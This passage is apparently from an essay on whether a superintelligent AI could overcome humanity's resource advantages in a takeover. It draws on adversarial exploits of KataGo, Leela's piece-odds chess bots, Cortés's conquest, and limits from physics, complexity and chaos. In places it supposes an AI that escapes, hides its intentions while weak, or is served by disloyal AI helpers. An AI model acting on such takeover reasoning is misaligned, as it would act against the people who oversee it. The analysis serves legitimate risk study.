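If a sceptic takes KataGo to stand for the AI, the example shows that an opponent far weaker in general can beat a superhuman player by finding a hole in its play. General superiority therefore does not guarantee victory over every opponent. But as a commenter on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* pointed out, the humans were carrying out a strategy that an AI had found with a large amount of computation. That AI also had as many practice games as it needed, against an opponent that could not learn from its losses. Developers can arrange such practice against a copy of their own AI, and have good reason to do so before releasing it, but they may not be able to arrange it against an AI that has escaped and keeps changing.

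KataGo can equally well stand for humanity. It had an excellent record, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in that time. Its estimate that it was winning was based on extensive experience that included no competent attack of this kind. This reading applies more directly to obstacle lists, since a list is also a defender's judgement that its position is safe. The failed defences resemble the sceptic's habit of adding each newly named route to the list of blocked ones.

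A player can also win despite having blind spots. Stockfish misjudges some "fortresses", positions in which the weaker side cannot make progress but cannot lose either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* shows one that a beginner can see is a draw but that Stockfish evaluates as winning. Stockfish still beats everyone because such positions are rare and its opponents can seldom steer the game into one. In Go, by contrast, the adversary could steer KataGo into building a ring in almost every game. So an AI's blind spots would help humanity only if people could find and exploit them in time.

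Go players were still beating the best programs in 2026. Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that players could now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", with chaotic moves that slowly wear them down. He thought this would have worked in his own match too, but called it exploiting a bug rather than winning on strength. His remarks come from 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-submitted post on a Chinese news portal that gives no game records.

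Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, won by more ordinary means. In July he beat KataGo by two games to one, starting each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). They had misjudged the gap between the best human and the best program in a game that experts have studied for centuries. Estimates of the gap between humanity and an AI may also be wrong, especially without any games to go on. Shin said he could not be confident of winning consistently with two stones, and that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

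### How strange superior moves are

Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* describes how Shin lost the first game of that match. KataGo's second move was one that human players seldom make. Shin thought it might even have been a small mistake, losing about one point, but it made a month of preparation useless. A plan that depends on the opponent playing as people usually do can fail against an unusual move, even a slightly weak one.

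Sanders, in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, argues from chess that a superintelligence's methods may look familiar to people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess without any human games, rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years. It lost only 24 of 1,200 games against the chess program Stockfish, yet experts can follow most of its moves, and many of the puzzling ones make sense once the experts play out a few variations. Sanders expects that a superintelligence designing a fusion power plant would start from known approaches, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments, as human engineers do, but would do these things better.

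This is good evidence against picturing superior strategy as magic. But Sanders counts a move as comprehensible if an expert can explain why it was a top candidate, which is much easier than thinking of it beforehand. Anyone writing an obstacle list has to do the harder task, because they must anticipate the routes a superintelligence could take. Even complete comprehension may not be enough to avoid losing. Sanders would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single one.

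Go also looks less reassuring than chess, as commenters on his post pointed out. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to measure how strongly the fate of each part of the board depended on the others, and summed this "tension" over the first 200 moves. Tension was fairly steady until it began to rise around 2008. It peaked in 2016–2019, after AlphaGo had beaten a top professional, and then settled above its old level. Players now leave more fights unresolved than they used to. AlphaGo cannot be the only cause, because the rise began before it, but the timing suggests that professionals learned from strong programs to play positions that they used to simplify.

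Chess players can learn from AlphaZero as well. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted concepts from its neural network that were missing from human play and chose positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's answers and then did better on new ones. The sample was tiny, but the result fits the experience of Go, where people also learned from superior moves after seeing them. Go professionals have had ten years to study AlphaGo's games, with only tournament results at stake, but people facing a takeover might have to recognise an unfamiliar strategy the first time anyone used it.

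### Is the argument circular or unfalsifiable?

An argument from superior skill is circular if it defines a superintelligence as an AI that would win. Any AI that lost would then not count as a superintelligence, so no result could count against the claim that a superintelligence would win, and the argument would give a sceptic no reason to change their mind.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose method they compare to theology. They mainly dispute the claim that AIs trained by present methods will have alien motives. They say Yudkowsky and Soares make no clear predictions in advance and treat whatever happens as compatible with the theory. This criticism concerns whether an AI would try to take over, not whether it could. But Barnett and colleagues also object to long chains of abstract reasoning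 about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist, and this objection applies to claims about ability too. They ask for predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, rather than unreasonably demanding evidence from one.

*Belief in Intelligence* calls the belief that Kasparov will beat Mr. G a falsifiable prediction, because it rests on Kasparov's earlier games against other people and could turn out to be wrong. A claim about AI can be falsifiable too if its defenders say in advance, based on other tests, which systems they count as strong and what those systems should be able to win. For example, they could predict how often AI teams will break into networks defended by human experts, or win war games against experienced officers. If systems with much better planning scores did no better in these contests, that would be evidence against the inference from strength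 to winning.

The rule that a stronger player beats every weaker one can be tested, and Wang and colleagues showed that it is false in Go. The sceptic's claim that the obstacles would stop any AI needs the same kind of testing. Today's AIs have not taken over, but this is very weak evidence that the obstacles would stop a superintelligence, because someone who expects a superintelligence to succeed would also expect today's AIs to fail.

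## How large a handicap better play can overcome

Humanity would enter a conflict holding nearly all the land, factories and weapons, so a chess game played at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, is a better comparison than an even game.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal described playing handicap games against Stockfish. He rated himself at about 1100, which would leave him practically no chance in an even game. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and about half when it played without its two bishops. When it was missing only a rook, he lost some 20 games in a row before drawing one and needed about 30 more to win one, a win rate of around 2 per cent. When it was missing only a knight, he lost every game.

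At queen odds, he tried to avoid serious blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual count (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn), he started with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. Once both sides had traded their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish would have few pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook was worth less to him than the usual five points, because a rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game. By the time he could use it, Stockfish had won back most of the difference. A government with a large army that it cannot use in the first weeks may be in a similar position.

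titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the amateur will lose, so there is no point in going into the details. titotal answered that, by the same reasoning, Stockfish should obviously be able to beat him without its queen, but it could not. He concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. He is certainly right about chess, since a lone king cannot checkmate anyone. But an argument from a list of obstacles depends on how large the imbalance has to be, and his measurements of that did not hold up for long.

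### Why Stockfish was the wrong opponent

Stockfish chooses the move that does best against the best reply. In an even game this makes it almost unbeatable. But when it is a queen down, every move loses to the best replies, so this method gives little reason to choose a move that sets a trap over one that loses slowly. titotal partly recognized this when he remarked that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds, because he could pick the traps that an amateur was likely to fall into.

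Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who also works on chess programs, described a choice between two losing moves in the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). The player could give up a rook, which loses slowly but surely, or move the king, which allows a forced checkmate. The checkmate begins with a sacrifice that even a grandmaster might miss. Against perfect play the king move loses sooner, but Kaufman would make it anyway, because a small chance of escape is better than practically none.

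*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, explains the principle with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses among the three at random, with equal probability, breaks even in the long run against any opponent, even one who always throws rock. To do better against that opponent, the player has to throw paper more often, but then an opponent who notices can win by throwing scissors. Stockfish takes roughly the first approach to chess. This makes sense for a program that mainly competes against other programs, but it made Stockfish a poor test of how large a handicap a superhuman player could give a human.

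Hintze measured handicaps even more indirectly in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, a 2022 preprint, by playing Stockfish against itself. Hintze combined 20 search depths with 21 choices of missing pieces and calculated how much each choice of missing pieces lowered the rating. Hintze warns that no chess engine plays like a human, and in odds games this difference turned out to matter a great deal.

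### How a program learned to play with pieces missing

Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project whose program, usually called Leela, follows the published method of AlphaZero. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead.

The volunteers began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. This helped a good deal at knight odds, but the results were less impressive at queen odds. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated Leela's strength at queen odds at about 1800 on Lichess, the level of a decent club player, in games where each player has about ten minutes. The network had learned from ordinary games, and its play got worse quickly as the number of missing pieces grew. Leela Chess Zero's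 *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when bishops were missing, the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weaknesses that their absence left among its pawns.

So the volunteers trained new networks for odds games, using a method described by Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and by a fellow developer. One network plays with a piece missing against a second network that other researchers had trained to imitate human players. The two never swap sides, so one colour always plays at odds and the other always plays like a human, mistakes included. The new network learns from 100,000 to 500,000 of these games how to play when it is behind and what a person is likely to overlook. The developers would have needed millions of games if they hadn't started from a network that already played well.

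The search had to change as well. An ordinary search spends its first few visits to a position on all the plausible replies and then concentrates on whichever reply turns out best for the opponent. In other words, the longer it runs, the closer the imagined opponent comes to perfection. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, introduced a search that stops this process early. After a fixed number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies, and from then on it draws replies at random in those proportions. If n is the number of visits before the freeze and n(a) the number that went to reply a, the program will imagine reply a with probability

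p(a) = n(a)/n

Suppose that a program is a queen down and is considering a trap. If the opponent makes the natural reply, the program's winning chances rise to 60 per cent, and if the opponent finds the one refutation they fall to 2 per cent. A quiet alternative leaves them at 10 per cent. Of the first ten visits, seven went to the natural reply and three to the refutation. With the proportions frozen, the trap is worth

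0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 2% ≈ 43%

and the program sets it. An ordinary search would go on to give nearly all its visits to the refutation, value the trap at close to 2 per cent and choose the quiet move.

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds, with a program of fixed strength as the opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with the new search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
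| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Longer ordinary searches eventually made the program worse at the task, because deeper searches refuted more of its best tricks. The new search raised its rating against people online by about 150 points.

Leela also avoids trades because a material deficit matters more when fewer pieces remain, which is also why titotal sought them. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) states that it is better to be behind "by a 9 to 8 ratio than by a 5 to 4 ratio". Leela will retreat a knight to a worse square to keep it on the board, and it aims for unusual pawn structures that its opponents have little experience with.

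### From Navara to Xiong

The Czech grandmaster David Navara played the first exhibition match in March 2024, when Leela had the contempt setting but no special network. At knight odds he won six games, drew two and lost two, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). In December the American Awonder Liang, rated almost the same as Navara, played the new network at the same handicap. He won one game, drew seven and lost six. The comparison is about as fair as two short matches allow, since the main difference between them was the training. Between those matches, the first such network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman 14 wins to 2 in 18 unofficial games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The best earlier result by any program at that handicap and speed was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses.

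Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who had helped IBM prepare its computer Deep Blue to play Kasparov in 1997, beat Leela 4½ to 3½ in January 2025, with Leela playing without one of its knights. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news article, reports that he won the first two games by locking the pawns into closed, symmetrical positions, a known weakness of chess programs. He lost the fifth after overlooking a move, and then played for safety. The last game ended in what a member of the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* called "a miracle draw" for Leela.

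Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, did much worse at knight odds that May, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. He won the first game, drew two and lost 13, for 2 points out of 16. Kaufman (2025) pointed out in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that this was a good result, because other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without winning any. Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds with even less time. Around the end of June he lost to the bot at rook odds by 9½ to 4½, although he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

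A stricter test took place at a chess club in Jerusalem in November 2025. The organisers offered prize money and ruled out cheating, and each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games at rook odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Its opponents were strong amateurs and minor title-holders with an average rating of 2166, and Leela performed like a player rated 2321. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to a dozen games at once.

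Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97 per cent, a score that Lichess calculates by checking each move with Stockfish. Some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The 97 per cent threshold is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, and somebody who starts far ahead and stays there will score high almost automatically. Still, the winners made practically no serious mistakes in a whole game, and a player who was careful by ordinary standards could start with an extra rook and lose.

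In March 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games at queen-for-knight odds, where Leela plays without its queen and the opponent without one knight. Several grandmasters tried and failed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reported that Jeffery Xiong, an American whose blitz rating is above 2700, lost on his first day, then returned and won by 20 points to 14. He had three minutes plus one second per move, and he said that many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, because it often closed the position so that the human could not break through without giving back material. The bot used a network that a volunteer had trained for rook odds because it had none for this handicap, so present methods may be able to produce a stronger opponent.

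### Thinking time and other distortions

Leela's best results come from fast games. In his match, Liang lost six and drew four of the ten games at three minutes plus two seconds per move, but won one and drew three of the four slower games. A player who is ahead on material mainly needs to avoid mistakes, and more time helps. From the Jerusalem games and from blitz games against members of the world's top 50, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that people play about 600 rating points better at rook odds with a long clock than with a short one. The usual estimate of this difference in normal chess is 500 points.

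The report estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would be an even match for Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 would be an even match at knight odds. So the best players in the world should still beat Leela when it starts without a knight, if they have a few hours. These estimates are rough, and the one for knight odds is based on very few slow games.

In the long games, however, the extra time goes mostly to the human. Leela still moved almost at once, because with the older search, thinking longer would have weakened its play. Judging by Joshi's figures, this limitation seems to have largely gone, at least at queen odds. A match in which both sides think for hours would therefore be a fairer test of what skill can do, and the results might be worse for the humans.

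Most of the remaining data come from more than a million casual games on Lichess, and they probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that graphs win rates for many combinations of missing pieces, suggests two reasons. People who start to win consistently get bored and stop, or move to a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Leela also moves fast, which tempts its opponents to do the same. A commenter added that players resign too readily because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems, but its result may understate Leela's strength, because most of the rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their official ratings. If these players were, Leela's performance was better than 2321.

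### How Sanders's estimate fared

In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, Sanders predicted that a grandmaster rated 2500 would reliably beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero started without its queen. AlphaZero is rated about 3500, and a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, a figure Sanders took from Kaufman. Removing the queen should therefore lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points, to 1500. A thousand-point difference would give the grandmaster an expected score of 99.7 per cent.

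This was probably right about AlphaZero itself. The closest measurement is of Leela at queen odds before the special training. It was rated 1800 on Lichess, which corresponds to a lower official rating, perhaps not far from 1500.

Sanders's conclusion was badly wrong for fast games as a statement about superhuman chess programs in general. By the end of 2025, a human needed nearly the strength of an international master, about 2400, to break even against Leela at queen odds in blitz, according to Leela Chess Zero. A 2500 player would then expect to score only 64 per cent. titotal, rated 1100, would expect to score about one point in 1,800 games, although he would do better if he took his time. In slow games, Sanders's conclusion probably still holds. Kaufman now values a queen at about twice as much as a rook in the starting position, and at 78 he still generally beats the queen-odds bot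 when he has enough time, as he wrote in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

The mistake was to treat a queen as worth a fixed number of rating points. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman says that a knight is worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player is about as strong as an international master, about 600 in Kaufman's own games with students, and perhaps 50 between eight-year-olds, who constantly lose pieces anyway. Extra material helps only if a player can keep it, and how hard that is depends on the opponent. Sanders's figure predates any opponent built to specialise in taking that material away.

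So titotal was right that there is a limit, but he measured it against a program that had not been trained for handicap games. There is still a limit against programs that have been. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life, lost repeatedly to Leela when it played without its queen. When it played without both bishops and both knights, they beat it within about ten games. The win took about 40 minutes, and Leela had so few pieces that they could check each possible threat. But for every handicap between a knight and a queen, experienced people had underestimated what a program could do, and the error was discovered only after somebody trained one for such games. A sceptic who argues that humanity's resources would be enough to withstand a superintelligence is relying on the same type of estimate. It would be more convincing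 if it came from trials against AI systems that developers had deliberately trained to exploit human mistakes.

### What chess leaves out

titotal warned that his experiment revealed very little about how much of an advantage people would need against a real AI. He listed several things that the real world has and chess lacks, among them secret information, new technology and betrayal, and he thought they all favoured the more intelligent side.

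Secrecy may be the most important difference from chess, where a player can see every enemy piece and knows that the game has begun. titotal imagines the world's militaries combining against an AI that they have caught early, while it still depends on people for its electricity, and he remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to your server farm. A commenter on his post objected that a clever AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest. If people do not know that they have an opponent, they will not use their advantages against it. Humanity would also play far better with months to deliberate than with minutes, but only if it knew that it was in a conflict.

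Chess pieces do not change sides either. Leela cannot use a rook it captures, whereas a human strategist who persuades an enemy general to defect gains an army and deprives the enemy of one. Chess players also cannot invent a new piece in the middle of a game, while new technology has often had a similar effect in war. Another commenter brought up strategy video games, in which designers give the computer large extra resources at the higher difficulty levels and good human players still beat it. These games are closer to a real conflict than chess is because they allow new technology and hidden moves.

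Other differences favour humanity. The material imbalance could be far greater than any chess handicap. In chess, titotal started with 30 per cent more material, whereas an AI confined to one company's computers would face the rest of the world. Leela's developers could also learn what people overlook from vast records of human games, and the bots could lose as often as necessary while their developers adjusted them. An AI could learn a great deal from records of frauds, elections and wars, but there is no record of how people respond to an attempted machine takeover, and the AI might not get a second attempt.

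Humanity might also have AI systems of its own. Every event described above excluded the most obvious human defence, asking another chess program for moves. The 2026 challenge would have refused its prize to anyone suspected of doing so. With an extra queen and Stockfish's advice, titotal could probably have beaten Leela in every game. He suggests that in real conflicts, too, a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people and has their resources might defeat a more intelligent one that does not cooperate. This is perhaps the best argument a sceptic can draw from odds chess, but it works only if the AIs helping humanity are loyal, and Karnofsky's scenario assumes they are not.

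Another difference is that people do not need to defeat an AI to avoid a takeover, so for them a draw might be as good as a win. By that measure, the Jerusalem players avoided losing 13 of their 31 games at rook odds, and Benjamin avoided losing seven of his eight at knight odds. Draws are also fairly easy to get, since Leela will usually allow a draw by repetition while it is far behind. But a draw ends a chess game, whereas an AI that people had held off could try again.

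*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an essay in Understanding AI, also calls chess a poor model. It suggests that large social systems may be too complex for anyone, however clever, to understand and control perfectly. That may well be true, but Leela wins without understanding a position perfectly, by making it complicated for both sides and then making fewer mistakes. Complexity protects the weaker side only where neither side can predict better than the other, as with the weather a year ahead.

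### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

People who expect an AI to overcome a huge disadvantage often cite Hernán Cortés. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Mexica, who ruled the city, so the conquest is not direct evidence of what superior intelligence can do. It does show that a small force can take over a large state without first matching its resources.

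Historians disagree about why Cortés won. Some mainly credit smallpox, which reached the capital in 1520, after the Mexica had driven the Spaniards out with heavy losses, and killed a large part of the population, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. If disease decided the war, Cortés was mainly lucky, and a modern attacker could not count on the same luck, though it might try to cause an epidemic deliberately. Other historians emphasize his local allies. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Mexica did most of the fighting in the final siege, so these historians see the war as largely one between Mexican states, with the Spaniards taking part. Smallpox killed Tlaxcalans as well, which makes it harder to argue that disease alone decided the war. The two explanations are compatible, and few historians now believe that Spanish guns and horses would have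 been enough on their own.

The allies matter more for obstacle lists. An adviser to the emperor who compared the number of Spaniards with the number of the city's warriors would have underestimated the attacking army, even with accurate counts, because he left out the allies. After Cortés was defeated in 1520, the Tlaxcalans also sheltered what was left of his force, which gave him a second chance.

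But his success was not typical. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led some 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four of them survived. A list of famous conquests leaves out expeditions like this, so it makes small forces look more dangerous than they usually were. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons to help Cortés against an old enemy, and they received privileges for it, but they still ended up under Spanish rule.

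## Limits that hold for every strategy

Nobody can say with much confidence how large a head start humanity would need, so a sceptic may look for obstacles that do not depend on the opponent's skill. No chess program can checkmate with a lone king, and no superintelligence can send a message faster than light. If takeover required something impossible like this, the sceptic could prove that it would fail, even if people had overlooked many strategies.

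### Physical law

Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, a personal essay, lists many such limits, among them the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computation must use. They leave an enormous amount of room. Light could reach the far side of the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, which is fast enough to coordinate any conspiracy. As for energy, Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

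E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which would pay for some 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts could power 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In the earlier example of AI copies, each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second to do a skilled person's work, so the power supply of one brain could in principle run 70,000 of them. Present chips need far more energy than this, but better engineering could reduce it.

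Raye also points out that much of the past has left no trace, and that observation alone cannot settle some questions about cause and effect. An AI would have to run experiments to answer those questions, and experiments take time. Still, Raye expects that a superintelligence could learn an enormous amount just by making better use of the computers already on Earth.

### Hard problems

Some problems are too large to solve by trying every possibility. Suppose a planner has to choose among 100 measures, and many combinations of them conflict. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 40,000 years. Ten more measures would make the search about a thousand times longer. But a computer can check a single proposed combination for conflicts almost at once.

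P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Most researchers have long believed that they differ. If they do, then for the hardest problems in NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

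Raye concludes that even a superintelligence would face exponentially growing searches when it makes plans and schedules. But P ≠ NP is a statement about the worst case. It implies that every algorithm will be slow on some cases, which may be rare or contrived, but not that it will be slow on typical ones. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve problems with more than a million variables, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest tour through 85,900 points, a case of the notoriously hard travelling salesman problem. Planners can also settle for less than the best answer, since an invader can still win if its supply lorries drive 5 per cent further than necessary.

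Computational hardness does help a defender in cryptography, where designers look for problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. Such problems might not exist even if P ≠ NP. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys of a common type of cipher at 10¹⁸ keys per second would take about ten trillion years. If the cipher has no hidden flaw, this keeps any intruder from breaking it, but not from stealing the key or bribing someone who has it.

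Computational limits also apply to people trying to stop an AI. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine from its code how every possible program will behave. Raye treats this as an obstacle for a superintelligence trying to predict a rival, but it is equally an obstacle for a safety team trying to predict a superintelligence. Again, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so either side may still be able to analyse the particular program it cares about.

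### The "no free lunch" theorem

In 2017, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, appealed to an even more general result, the "no free lunch" theorem. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, quotes his argument at length.

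A small case shows why this is true. Three coin tosses can come out in eight ways. For each result of the first two tosses, one sequence continues with heads and one with tails. So any rule for predicting the third toss from the first two, however clever, is right for exactly four of the eight sequences.

MIRI accepts the theorem but replies that the real world does not present all possible problems equally often. Its example is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

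(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule does well with any biased coin and loses very little with a fair one. Averaged over all possible sequences, it does no better than guessing, but only because that average weights every sequence equally and most sequences have no pattern. Someone who thought all sequences were equally likely would still give tails a probability of one half after a thousand heads in a row.

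MIRI is clearly right about the theorem. If it ruled out a generally capable AI, it would also rule out generally capable people, yet people evolved on the savannah and have walked on the Moon. Chollet also made the separate empirical claim that every known intelligence is specialised. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. MIRI answered that people have learned to control cars and aeroplanes, which evolution did not prepare them for. KataGo's blunders with rings of stones give Chollet's claim some support, but no theorem guarantees that the next system will have a similar weakness.

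### How chaos limits forecasting

Chaos is a more serious limit, because it affects things that a planner would very much like to know. In a chaotic system, small errors of measurement grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ and the growth rate is λ, the error after a time t is roughly δe^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, and solving for the time gives the forecasting horizon:

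T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the physics, point out that T depends mostly on λ and only very weakly on δ. If errors double every two days, for example, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately then adds

ln(1000)/0.35 ≈ 20 days

A thousandfold improvement in the measurements is about ten doublings of precision. Each doubling extends the forecast by two days, so each thousandfold improvement extends it by about 20 days. Forecasting a whole year further ahead would require measurements better by a factor of about 10⁵⁵, which is physically impossible.

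The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict than the formula implies. The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, but small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement may add less time to the forecast than the one before. If the first improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the last, the total could never exceed ten days. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that there seems to be a fixed horizon "no matter how small the initial uncertainty". Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, had noted that nobody had proved this for the equations of fluid motion, though simulations and actual forecasts suggested that something close to it was true. They added that the effect is intermittent and that forecasters can often tell in advance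 when it will occur.

*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used repeated runs of leading weather models, each from slightly different starting conditions, to estimate how far ahead weather can be predicted. Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather reached about ten days. Cutting the initial errors to a tenth added at most five days, whereas it would add almost seven if errors simply doubled every two days. In one test, the researchers changed the starting conditions by a tenth of the usual measurement error. Fifteen days later, the new forecast differed from the original about as much as the original differed from the real weather.

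Not everyone accepts a limit of two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used the recorded weather and GraphCast, an AI weather model, to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would have improved its forecasts. With these changes, GraphCast's forecasts stayed better than chance for 33 days. The method requires knowing how the weather turned out, so nobody can use it in advance. Some of the changes also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since they reduced its errors at four days by 62 per cent but those of a second model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 per cent. The work gives good reason to doubt that the limit is exactly two weeks, but little reason to expect that anyone could forecast next year's weather.

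### Forecasters had not reached the ceiling

A limit on all possible forecasters does not show how close present forecasters are to it. The US National Hurricane Center began using an AI model from Google DeepMind in 2025. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026). A week before Hurricane Isaias formed, the model showed that it could. Conventional models first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

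Meteorologists had worked on this problem for decades with supercomputers, yet a new model that learned patterns from thousands of past storms gained a day's worth of accuracy they had missed. It did so without finer measurements of the air. KJZZ reports that most of the people who build such models are not meteorologists.

Researchers once estimated that forecasting the weather from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models manage with about 40 years. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next. It was a sound objection to that method, but people mistakenly applied it to every other method too.

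Hassanzadeh and colleagues also attribute the models' success to their training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air. The models therefore learn the average effect of those motions without the rapid errors that come with them. A version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in daily steps stays useful for 9.3 days, while one that uses hourly steps, and behaves more like the real atmosphere, stays useful for only two. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) confirms that four recent AI models still fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. A forecaster can therefore do better by leaving out details that nobody can predict.

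Hurricane forecasting also gives the sceptic some support, because more intelligence cannot fully replace data that nobody has collected. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, argues that AI struggles with sudden changes in a storm's strength mainly because detailed measurements from the open ocean are scarce. In September 2026, for example, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to the highest category in 24 hours. Still, Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly, about three days before it hit Jamaica in 2025.

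### From pinball to people

The fullest argument that chaos would limit a superintelligence is in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), from the research group AI Impacts. Heninger and Johnson argue that even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, if it still obeyed the laws of physics, would be unable to make most long-range predictions about chaotic systems. They also argue that intelligence is much less useful to someone who cannot predict the results of a plan.

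Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example. Three round posts, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand 5 centimetres (L) apart, and a ball bounces between them without friction. Because the posts are curved, each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by at least

2L/R = 5

Suppose that the player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces the error is

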